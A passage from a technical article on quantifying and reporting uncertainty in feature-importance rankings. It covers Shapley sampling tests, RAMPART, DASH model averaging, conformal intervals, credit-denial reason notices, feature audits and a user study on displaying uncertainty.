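3. Stop at the first failure and report the places confirmed so far.

When all scores have the same noise σ, the runner-up is the hardest rival to beat, and the p-value for that comparison is

$$p = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

The factor of 2 accounts for choosing the leader after seeing the scores. In the eight-feature model, A passes easily and B passes with *p* = 0.0015. C leads D by 0.05, which gives *p* = 0.077. The procedure therefore confirms two places at the 5% level and three at the 10% level.

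The procedure needs no correction for multiple tests. Requiring a feature to score higher than every feature it is compared with makes it less likely to pass. The procedure also stops at the first failure, so it can make a false claim only if it passes the first test whose claim is false, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The required gap between neighbors is therefore 0.055 instead of 0.088. If B's score were 0.20, its lead of 0.07 over C would confirm second place here, while the all-pairs method would give B an interval of 2 to 3. On the German Credit data, Goldwasser and Hooker's procedure also tended to confirm more places than the all-pairs method.

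A second procedure tests whether the top-*k* set is right, ignoring the order inside it. Each of the *k* features must beat every feature outside the set. If B's score were 0.39, almost level with A's, the first procedure would confirm nothing, because A and B would be too close to rank, but the second would easily confirm that they are the top two.

The guarantee holds only if the user chooses *k* before seeing the scores. Measurements of k-stability showed that a top six can be easier to separate from the rest than a top four, but a user who looks for the widest gap in the scores and then tests the set above it loses the guarantee.

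Both procedures assume that the scores are unbiased, normally distributed and independent, with known variances. Basic Shapley sampling comes close to meeting these assumptions, since it draws separate subsets for each feature. Kernel SHAP violates independence because its features share samples. Goldwasser and Hooker considered tests that allow for correlation, but those needed an assumption they found at least as worrying as independence.

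The procedures kept the error rate below the chosen level with both methods. Goldwasser and Hooker explained 30 inputs from each of five datasets 50 times each, and took the most common result for each input as the truth. Even for the worst input, the share of runs with a false claim was at most 4% at the 5% level, 8% at the 10% level and 12% at the 20% level. Runs that confirmed nothing counted as correct, so the error rate is low partly because the procedures made few claims.

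### Sampling until the ranking is settled

Drawing more samples after a failed test and retesting until it passes breaks the test's guarantee, because each new test is another chance for noise to look like a real difference. If two features are exactly tied, a single test at the 5% level wrongly separates them 5% of the time. Testing after each of ten equal batches, and stopping at the first test that passes, wrongly separates them about 19% of the time.

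Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms for this problem. SPRT-SHAP uses a *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for data that arrive gradually. It compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the leader is truly ahead and that it isn't. With equal noise, the ratio for the leader and runner-up works out to

$$T = \frac{e^{z^2/2}}{2\,\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{gap}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}$$

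The algorithm stops once *T* reaches (1 − β)/α, where α is the allowed chance of a false claim and β is the allowed chance of missing a real difference. For α = 5% and β = 20%, the threshold is 16, which requires *z* = 2.63 instead of 1.96, and therefore about 80% more samples for the same gap.

StableSHAP, the other algorithm, keeps the ordinary test. When that test can't separate two features, the algorithm discards their samples, estimates how many new ones it needs to separate them, and starts again for those two only, so it uses few samples on features whose place inside or outside the top ranks is clear. In one explanation of an income prediction, the top feature, marital status, needed only the initial 100 samples.

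Goldwasser and Hooker compared StableSHAP with ordinary Shapley sampling on 30 predictions, giving both methods the same total number of samples. Ordinary sampling, which divides the samples equally among the features, had a higher error rate in every setting. Its error rate often exceeded the maximum that StableSHAP guarantees, while StableSHAP's stayed within that limit.

Across all five datasets, StableSHAP's highest error rate was 10% when the allowed rate was 10%, and 20% when the allowed rate was 20%. SPRT-SHAP's error rate was at most 8% in both cases, but it could almost never confirm the order of the top five inputs within its limit of 50,000 samples.

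These results don't fully establish that either algorithm is safe when features are nearly tied. Wald's guarantee applies when the alternative hypothesis is fixed in advance, but SPRT-SHAP chooses the gap that best fits the data so far. Its rule amounts to a fixed threshold for *z*, and with unlimited sampling, the *z* of two tied features will eventually cross any fixed threshold. StableSHAP's repeated tests are independent because each uses fresh samples, but the chance of a false pass still grows with each test. For two tied features, three 5% tests give a 14% chance of at least one false pass. The sample budgets limit this problem, but the experiments used only inputs for which the algorithm succeeded in at least 90% of runs, which probably excluded most near ties.

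A simple alternative is to decide beforehand how many times to check and divide the 5% by that number. For ten checks, this requires *z* = 2.81 each time. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method for clinical trials, which Goldwasser and Hooker mention as a possible improvement, lowers this to about 2.56.

### Spending the effort on the leading features

*Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen, Tang and Allen, 2025) also concentrates computation on the top features, but trains new models in each round. Its method, RAMPART, is for problems such as choosing ten genes out of a thousand for laboratory tests. RAMPART draws a random *minipatch*, a small subset of both the rows and the features, trains a model on it, and ranks its features. After thousands of minipatches, it averages each feature's ranks, drops the lower-ranked half, and repeats the process with the rest. Each remaining feature appears in more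 minipatches every round, so later rounds can separate features of similar importance.

Chen and colleagues tested RAMPART on simulated data with 500 features, ten of which affected the outcome, with strengths proportional to 10, 9, 8, ..., 1. They ran 100 simulations per setting and compared its rankings with those from SHAP, permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled) and each model's built-in scores. RAMPART consistently ranked the top ten most accurately. Its lead was largest when the signal was strong and when neighboring features were correlated. It was also more accurate than the same method without the halving step, using a similar amount of computation.

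There is a proof that the method finds the correct top *k*, but it is of little practical use for choosing the number of minipatches. For the version without halving, the proof requires

$$\frac{16\,M(M-1)^2}{(2q-1)^2\,m}\,\ln\frac{4kM}{\delta}$$

minipatches, where *M* is the number of features, *m* is the number in each minipatch, *q* is the chance that a minipatch puts two features in the right order, and δ is the allowed chance of error. For the top ten of 500 features, with *m* = 10, *q* = 0.9 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 4 billion. The simulations used about 10,000.

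The proof also assumes that *q* is above one half for every pair, which may not hold when features are correlated. In the correlated simulations, the first three features have strengths of 10, 9 and 8, and neighbors have a correlation of 0.5. A minipatch that contains the first two features but none of the other relevant ones will give them coefficients of about 10 and 16, because the second coefficient includes much of the effect of the missing features. The minipatch therefore ranks the second feature first. With 500 features and ten per minipatch, fewer than 2% of the minipatches that contain the first two features also contain the third. This share rises once the pool has shrunk, which may be one reason halving helped most with correlated features.

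RAMPART returns a ranking without intervals. Running it again on the same data would show how much the ranking depends on the random minipatches, but not how much the ranking would change with new data.

### Averaging over retrained models

Checking whether a ranking holds across equally good models requires training several of them. Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH, which averages SHAP scores over about 25 models trained with different random seeds. The averaging affects only the explanation, so the deployed model and its predictions stay the same.

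Simulations show why resampling the data for a single model isn't enough. Among features with a correlation of 0.9, two explanations, each of a single model, put a pair of features in opposite orders 18.7% of the time. When each explanation was bootstrapped, the rate was 18.8%, while averaging over 25 models reduced it to 3.7%. Another method, which left pairs unordered if their confidence intervals overlapped, had a rate of 3.1% but ordered only about 55% of the pairs.

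To decide which features to report as tied, Caraker and colleagues calculate for each pair

$$Z = \frac{|\text{average difference in score}|}{s/\sqrt{R}}$$

where *R* is the number of models and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between models. A pair with *Z* below 1.96 counts as tied. This is the pairwise test from Neuhof and Benjamini's method, with retrained models as the rows but without the correction for multiple tests. With 30 features there are 435 pairs, so if all of them were tied, about 22 would pass anyway. The threshold is also too low for the five models that Caraker and colleagues suggest for a first check. With so few models, *s* is itself uncertain, and two tied features would pass about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

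If a pair of features passes the test, their average order is probably right, but the next model may still reverse it. Caraker and colleagues state that pairs with *Z* above 1.96 change order in at most about 2.5% of models. But with 25 models, *Z* = 1.96 corresponds to a gap of 0.39 standard deviations, and their own formula predicts that 35% of single models will reverse such a pair. To keep the predicted rate below 10%, the gap would have to be 1.28 standard deviations, or *Z* = 6.4 with 25 models. The formula may overestimate reversals, however. On six real datasets, pairs with gaps below 0.5 standard deviations changed order 18% of the time, while the formula predicted 40%.

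They also give a formula for the number of models needed to have a 95% chance that the averages are in the right order:

$$R = 2.71\,\left(\frac{s}{\text{gap}}\right)^2$$

The gap between the two nearly tied tumor measurements in the breast cancer data is about 0.15*s*, so this comes to 120 models. More are needed to *show* that the order is right, because with 120 models this pair would reach *Z* = 1.96 only about 38% of the time. An 80% chance of reaching it would take about 350 models.

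With averages of 25 models, this pair changed order 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report that the order stopped changing at 50 models, which seems much better than the formula predicts, but they had only 50 models in total, so every average used the same 50 models and had to give the same order.

For people who can't train many models, Caraker and colleagues offer a quick check that compares how often a single tree ensemble splits on each feature. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 feature pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs. A flag is therefore a good reason to train more models. They also treat the absence of flags as evidence that one model's ranking is reliable, but the check misses too many unstable pairs to support that.

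### Predicting the next score

*Conformal* intervals predict what the next model will do, which the *Z* test does not. Suppose we train 19 models and calculate the difference between two features' scores in each. If we train a 20th in the same way, each of the 20 differences is equally likely to be the smallest, so the new one has a 5% chance of being below all the others. For a pair chosen in advance, a rule that predicts the same order whenever all 19 models agree will therefore be wrong at most 5% of the time. The differences don't need to be normally distributed. Unlike an interval for an average, a conformal interval doesn't shrink to a point as the number of models grows, because individual models keep varying.

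Interval-valued Shapley scores address uncertainty in the prediction itself. If a model outputs a range instead of a number, every *v*(*S*) in the Shapley formula is a range, and so is every score. Subtracting ranges adds their widths. If adding a feature moves the output from 0.5 ± 0.05 to 0.9 ± 0.05, the change is 0.4 ± 0.1. The ± 0.1 is a worst case, since the errors in the two outputs are often similar and partly cancel.

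If the intervals for all the scores hold simultaneously, a feature's rank interval can be found by counting the features whose intervals lie entirely above or below its own. However, rank intervals found this way can be wider than necessary. In the eight-feature model, a Bonferroni correction over eight intervals widens each to ±0.055, so two features' scores must be 0.109 apart for their intervals not to overlap. B then gets a rank interval of 2 to 3, although a direct test of the differences puts it second.

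### What an interval leaves out

A rank interval covers only what changed between the repetitions that went into it:

| Method | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neuhof and Benjamini, one row per data point | Which data points the global score averages over | Retraining, and any background sample that all rows share |
| Goldwasser and Hooker, for one prediction | Random sampling in the attribution method | Retraining |
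| RAMPART | Averages over subsets of rows and features, without an interval | New data |
| DASH and its *Z* test | Random seeds, and data splits if they change too | Whatever stays fixed across the models |
| Conformal intervals over retrained models | The next model trained in the same way | Changes in the data source or training method |
| Interval-valued Shapley scores | Uncertainty in the model's output | Sampling and retraining, unless the output range includes them |

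What varies between the models can change the conclusion considerably. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found 162 unstable pairs out of 435 when each model had its own split into training and test data, and 102 when they kept both sets fixed and changed only the seed.

Neuhof and Benjamini describe their framework as covering one source of variation at a time. But if each repetition retrains the model, draws new background data and explains new cases, the differences between rows reflect all three sources at once. This is probably the best default for a global ranking meant to hold beyond one model, although it doesn't show which source adds the most variation.

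The rows also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with a single dataset. In one example, Neuhof and Benjamini retrained a model on samples of about 3,000 records from a dataset of 6,172. Any two such samples share about half of their records, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on new data would. Intervals from these models will tend to understate how much the ranks would vary with new data.

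Repeating the attribution doesn't reveal an error that is the same in every run, such as the misleading zero gradient in the ReLU example or attribution patching's underestimate of an important GPT-2 head. More runs can only narrow the interval around the wrong rank. Detecting such an error requires changing the input or the component and measuring the effect on the model.

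## Reporting and using an uncertain ranking

A bar chart of sorted scores doesn't show which inputs would keep their rank in a second run. A few extra lines can supply this information, and which of them matter most depends on how the reader will use the ranking.

### What to put in a report

The report should name the attribution method and give every setting needed to repeat it, such as the number of samples and the background data. It should also state whether the scores describe one prediction or a whole dataset, and whether the ranking orders features by the absolute values of their scores.

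Calling a ranking "stable" means little unless the report also names the source of variation. Caraker and colleagues compared two sources using neural networks trained on the breast cancer data. When they kept one network and repeated Kernel SHAP 20 times with different samples of 50 background rows, 47 of the 435 feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of runs. When they trained 20 networks, 380 pairs did. Someone who ran only the first test could report that 89% of the pairs were stable, which would be true of one network's explanation but badly misleading about which features matter for the diagnosis.

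Ranks can be reported as intervals or as tiers of tied features. Tiers are easier to read but can hide real differences. In the eight-feature model with noise of 0.02 per score, the data can't separate C from F or F from H, but C is significantly above H, and putting all three in one tier would hide that difference.

The report should also name the last place at which the order is supported, and the significance level. Finally, it needs a deletion result, with the replacement values and a random control, because repeated runs can't reveal an error that is the same every time. Here is a short report on the eight-feature model:

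> The scores are Shapley values for one prediction by one trained model, estimated from 100 random samples per feature. Features that were left out took random values from background data. The ranking uses absolute scores. A (0.40) is first and B (0.22) is second. C (0.13) is between 3rd and 6th. D (0.08), E (0.06) and F (0.05) are between 3rd and 8th, and G (0.04) and H (0.02) are between 4th and 8th. These ranges are simultaneous 95% intervals. The order below second place is uncertain, except that C ranks above G and H. The ranges cover only the random sampling in the explanation. Another model trained on the same data could have a different ranking. Setting A and B to their average values, where they contribute nothing, lowers the output from 1.00 to 0.38. Doing the same to two random features lowers it to 0.75 on average.

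The ranges require no extra model runs because they come from the same samples as the scores. The random control requires at most 28 runs, one for each pair of features. If the features had no natural replacement value, the last paragraph should give results for at least two possible values.

Caraker and colleagues provide template wording for correlated features whose order can change when the model is retrained. A writer using it names the group, estimates how often its members change order, and advises readers to treat them as interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting the group's total score. A lender might then report income and debt-to-income ratio as joint leading risk factors instead of picking one.

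However, correlation alone doesn't justify reporting two inputs as tied. In the Lending Club data, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much and the order was stable. Adding up absolute scores can also make a group's total misleading. If income raises a prediction by 0.3 and the debt ratio lowers it by 0.3, the total is 0.6, though removing both might not change the prediction. It would be safer to remove the whole group and report the change in the output.

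### A statistical table for global SHAP

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, propose a format that resembles the regression tables in scientific papers. It works for models that predict a number:

1. Rank the features by average absolute SHAP value and keep the top *k*.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the *model's output* from those features, with everything scaled to a standard deviation of 1.
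3. List each feature's SHAP score and rank, followed by its regression coefficient, standard error, confidence interval and p-value.
4. Below the table, report how much of the variation in the model's output the regression explains (its *fidelity*), and how much the coefficients change when the rows are resampled.

The coefficients add a direction, which a ranking by absolute size leaves out. But an important feature may have no overall direction. Kim and colleagues prove this with a model of the form

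$$f(x_1,x_2) = a\,(x_1^2 - 1) + c\,x_2$$

where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and *x*₁ is symmetric. With normally distributed features, *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the global SHAP scores are 0.97 for *x*₁ and 0.40 for *x*₂. The most important feature has a coefficient of zero, because high and low values of *x*₁ both raise the output. The second feature has a coefficient of 0.33. Fidelity is only 11%, which warns the reader that a linear summary misses most of what the model does.

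The table's uncertainty columns describe the coefficients, so the SHAP rank next to them has no error bar. The p-values are also calculated as if the selected features were fixed. If the features ranked *k* and *k* + 1 are nearly tied, another sample could put a different feature in the table and change the other coefficients. A column of rank intervals would add the missing error bars and show when the selection is uncertain.

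### Shortlisting genes or variables

A laboratory that can test ten genes needs to know which ten rank highest, but not their order. In the eight-feature model, the rank intervals show that A and B are certain to be in the top three and that any of C to F could be the third. A laboratory that can run six tests should therefore test A to F. If it can run only three, it should test A, B and C, though C is a best guess.

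Caraker and colleagues suggest that variable selection can use any member of an unstable correlated group, since the choice doesn't affect the model's quality. That is reasonable for someone who wants a smaller model but poor advice for a biologist, because one of two correlated genes may cause the disease while the other merely varies with it. A shortlist for further research should include every member of the group.

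Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues describe an anonymized motor insurance case in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*. A data scientist had over 500 features for predicting claims, and the top 40 supplied about 80% of the model's predictive power. She trained several models on different subsets, all with excellent accuracy. Cutting the list this way requires only a good set of features, not an exact ranking, and cross-validation can check whether accuracy holds up.

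She then used SHAP to choose between the models. In some, past accidents lowered the predicted risk for some drivers. She and a colleague found this implausible, so they discarded every model that used driving history. The model they deployed rated more new customers as low risk, which created extra manual work, and she withdrew it early. She couldn't confirm that its predictions were wrong, because the claims data would take months to arrive. But a few odd-looking explanations were weak grounds for removing a whole group of features.

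### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant why, or that she has a right to know. These notices are meant to make lending more transparent and to help protect applicants from discrimination, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says in its official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, that lenders must disclose all the principal reasons. The CFPB sets no fixed number but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

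An ordinary attribution ranking isn't suitable for explaining a credit denial because it sorts by absolute size, so a high income could rank first even though it counted in the applicant's favor. For credit-scoring systems, the commentary accepts two methods, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. One picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total score met or slightly exceeded the passing minimum. The other uses the average for all applicants instead.

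The two methods can produce different lists. Suppose three reasons are clear under both, and the fourth is either length of residence or recent credit inquiries. Her points for residence are 12 below the average for applicants who narrowly passed and 8 below the average for all applicants. Her points for inquiries are 10 and 12 below those averages. The first method therefore gives residence as the fourth reason, and the second gives inquiries.

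Sampling noise can also change which reasons make the same cutoff. If the eight contributions counted toward a refusal, the four reasons would be A to D. But D leads E by only 0.02, so with noise of 0.02, at least 24% of runs would produce a different set of four. A list of three would change in only 4% to 5% of runs, and a list of five in at least 36%. The lender can't choose the length for stability alone, though, because D may be a principal reason. It should draw more samples and, if D and E are still nearly tied, list both. The commentary sets no maximum, so a fifth reason is allowed.

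Retraining a model can change the reasons it gives for refusing an applicant. In the simulation by Caraker and colleagues, the main reason depended on the model for 43% of refused applicants, and the top two reasons did for 72%. They recommend averaging the explanations of 25 models. But the commentary requires reasons to describe the factors the lender scored, and 24 of those models had no part in the decision. The average could therefore include a reason that had little effect on the decision of the model in use.

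One solution is to base the decision on the average of all 25 models' predictions. Shaikhina and colleagues prove that the Shapley values of such an averaged prediction are the averages of the individual models' Shapley values. The averaged explanation then describes the system that refused the applicant. This result applies to signed scores for one prediction, the kind a refusal notice needs.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that gave more specific guidance on AI, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* page records. The first, from 2022, covered lenders' duty to give notices when they use complex algorithms, and is summarized in the law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. The second, from 2023, told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB sample forms if its reasons didn't specifically and accurately match the real ones. The requirement to give accurate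 principal reasons doesn't depend on those circulars, because it is in the regulation and its commentary.

### Checking that a model doesn't use a feature

An auditor checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's sex or postcode can't conclude from a low rank that the model ignores that feature. A low rank only means that other features have larger scores. H, for example, ranks last in the eight-feature model but still contributes to the output. A feature can also have a tiny global score because it strongly affects the output for very few people.

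Caraker and colleagues prove a related result about *proxies*, features that carry information about a protected characteristic, as a postcode can about race. If a proxy and an acceptable feature are correlated and about equally important, the proxy ranks higher in about half of all retrained models. They conclude that, in such cases, a SHAP audit of a single model is no more reliable than a coin flip.

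This is true of an audit meant to judge the training process, but two auditors who examine the same deployed model with enough samples will get the same ranking. And if the two features matter about equally, the model relies on the proxy even when it ranks second. The more basic mistake is to judge whether a model uses a feature by where that feature ranks.

It is better for the auditor to test the feature directly by changing it in real applications, leaving everything else alone, and recording how far the score moves and how many decisions change. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen applicants gets a different decision, the auditor can be 95% confident that the change would alter the decision for fewer than 0.1% of all applicants. With one alternative value per applicant, this takes 6,000 model runs, about as many as Kernel SHAP needs for a few explanations.

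The test can miss a feature that has a close substitute, since the model may get the same information from the substitute. The auditor should therefore also change the two together. Even then, the test shows only what the model uses. To find out whether it treats groups differently, the auditor has to compare their outcomes. Differences in outcomes now matter less in US credit law. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 amended the regulation to remove liability based on unequal effects.

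### Does showing uncertainty help people decide?

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested this with a wine-rating task. For each wine, participants saw five chemical measurements and a system's predicted quality score from 0 to 100, and had to accept the wine if they thought it scored above 50. Two of the measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint, were uncertain. Some participants saw ordinary attribution scores, and others saw each score with a 90% margin of error.

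A third display *suppressed* the uncertain features by lowering their scores and raising those of others. A fourth combined suppression with margins of error, and the fifth, a control, showed no attributions. Each person used two of the five displays, each for 15 wines, and the analysis covered 131 people.

Margins of error slowed decisions from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. People got 12.0 of 15 wines right with the margins and 12.6 without, which was not a significant difference. Trust and confidence didn't improve significantly either. Suppression raised the number of correct answers by 1.29 and didn't significantly slow decisions.

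Interviews with 12 other people suggest why the margins didn't help. One participant became less certain of the overall prediction, although the margins only split up uncertainty that was already on the screen. Some considered only the worst case, while another accepted a borderline wine because it might score above 50. One woman believed that low vinegar taint should improve a wine, but the attribution for taint was −0.1 with a margin of 1.0, and she used the margin to justify adding a point to her estimate. In an earlier pilot, many people couldn't read plots of the full distributions, so the researchers switched to plain numbers.

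This is useful evidence about how people read margins of error, but it doesn't show that hiding uncertainty is better. The system was right about every wine, so any display that made people follow it more closely would have improved their results. For the same reason, the study couldn't show the main benefit of displaying uncertainty, which is helping people know when to doubt the system. The study also concerned uncertain measurements rather than uncertain ranks.

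Suppression also changes the ranking. In one example, it cut alcohol's score from 2.5 to 1.3 and raised sulphites' score from 0.9 to 1.4, which moved sulphites into first place. People may find that ranking easier to use, but it is a less accurate account of what the original model did. Wang and colleagues let participants switch back to the original scores, and any system that suppresses scores should offer the same option.

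### The case for a top-k list, and against it

The wine study gives some support for reporting a plain list of the top few features. A short list is quick to read, leaves out the lowest-ranked features, whose order is often noise, and contains no margins for people to misinterpret. It is also easier to confirm which features belong on the list than to confirm their order.

But a list of fixed length can include one of two nearly tied features and leave out the other, as with D and E. Numbering the list also implies an order that may not exist, and readers may assume that the model ignores everything left out. When features are correlated, a list of five can contain five versions of the same measurement.

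For most readers, the best compromise is a short list whose length depends on the evidence. It should include near ties at the cutoff and number only the ranks that the data support. For the eight-feature model, the list might read "1. A; 2. B; then probably C, with smaller contributions from other features." The full intervals can go in the technical documentation. Auditors and scientists choosing what to study next need more than the short list.

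### Deciding which predictions to explain

Some rankings may be too unreliable to be worth computing. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses the model's uncertainty to find them in advance. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many trees. If the trees disagree about an input, the training data probably included too few cases like it. Measuring that disagreement takes almost no extra computation, since the trees have already made their predictions.

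Shaikhina and colleagues found that explanations vary more for inputs with more uncertain predictions. On census data, the variance of exact Shapley scores across retrained models was 0.39 for the most uncertain inputs and 0.07 for the rest. This is partly because Shapley values add up to the prediction, so when the models' predictions differ, their scores must differ too. SmoothGrad scores, which don't have to add up to the prediction, varied about equally for both groups.

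The gating study added random noise to 500 test inputs from each of three datasets and compared the SHAP rankings before and after. It counted a ranking as stable if the Kendall correlation was at least 0.7. Skipping the most uncertain half of the inputs halved the cost and gave these results for random forests:

| Dataset | Stable, all inputs | Stable, after skipping half | Stable explanations kept |
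|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 57% |
| Dry Bean | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 57% |

The first column follows from the other two. On Rice, 88% of the inputs had stable explanations and the rule kept only half of the inputs, so losing 43% of the stable explanations was unavoidable. Skipping only 10% of the inputs would have kept 96% of the stable explanations, and 94% of the remaining explanations would have been stable. On Wine, the rule kept 57% of the stable explanations, which is a weak result because a perfect rule would have kept 78% and choosing inputs at random would have kept 50%.

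The savings are similar for slower methods. If measuring uncertainty takes *m* model runs, an explanation takes *d*, and the rule skips a share ν of the inputs, the cost relative to explaining everything is

$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1-\nu)$$

For a neural network explained with LIME, *m* was 50 and *d* was 5,000, so skipping half the inputs reduced computation to 51% of the original amount. Average stability rose on Dry Bean and Rice but fell slightly on Wine, from 0.747 to 0.725.

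The study also reports that explanations of low-uncertainty predictions are more faithful, because deleting their top features changed the output more. This comparison needs a control that deletes random features in each group, because an uncertain prediction may depend on many small contributions. Deleting its top features would then change the output only slightly, even if the ranking were perfect.

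A researcher who wants a reliable sample from a large dataset can skip explanations, but a lender must give reasons to every refused applicant, including those the model was least sure about. The study suggests using the same signal to send uncertain cases to a more thorough method. That would reduce sampling error, but it can't stabilize a ranking that changes because the model has too little data.
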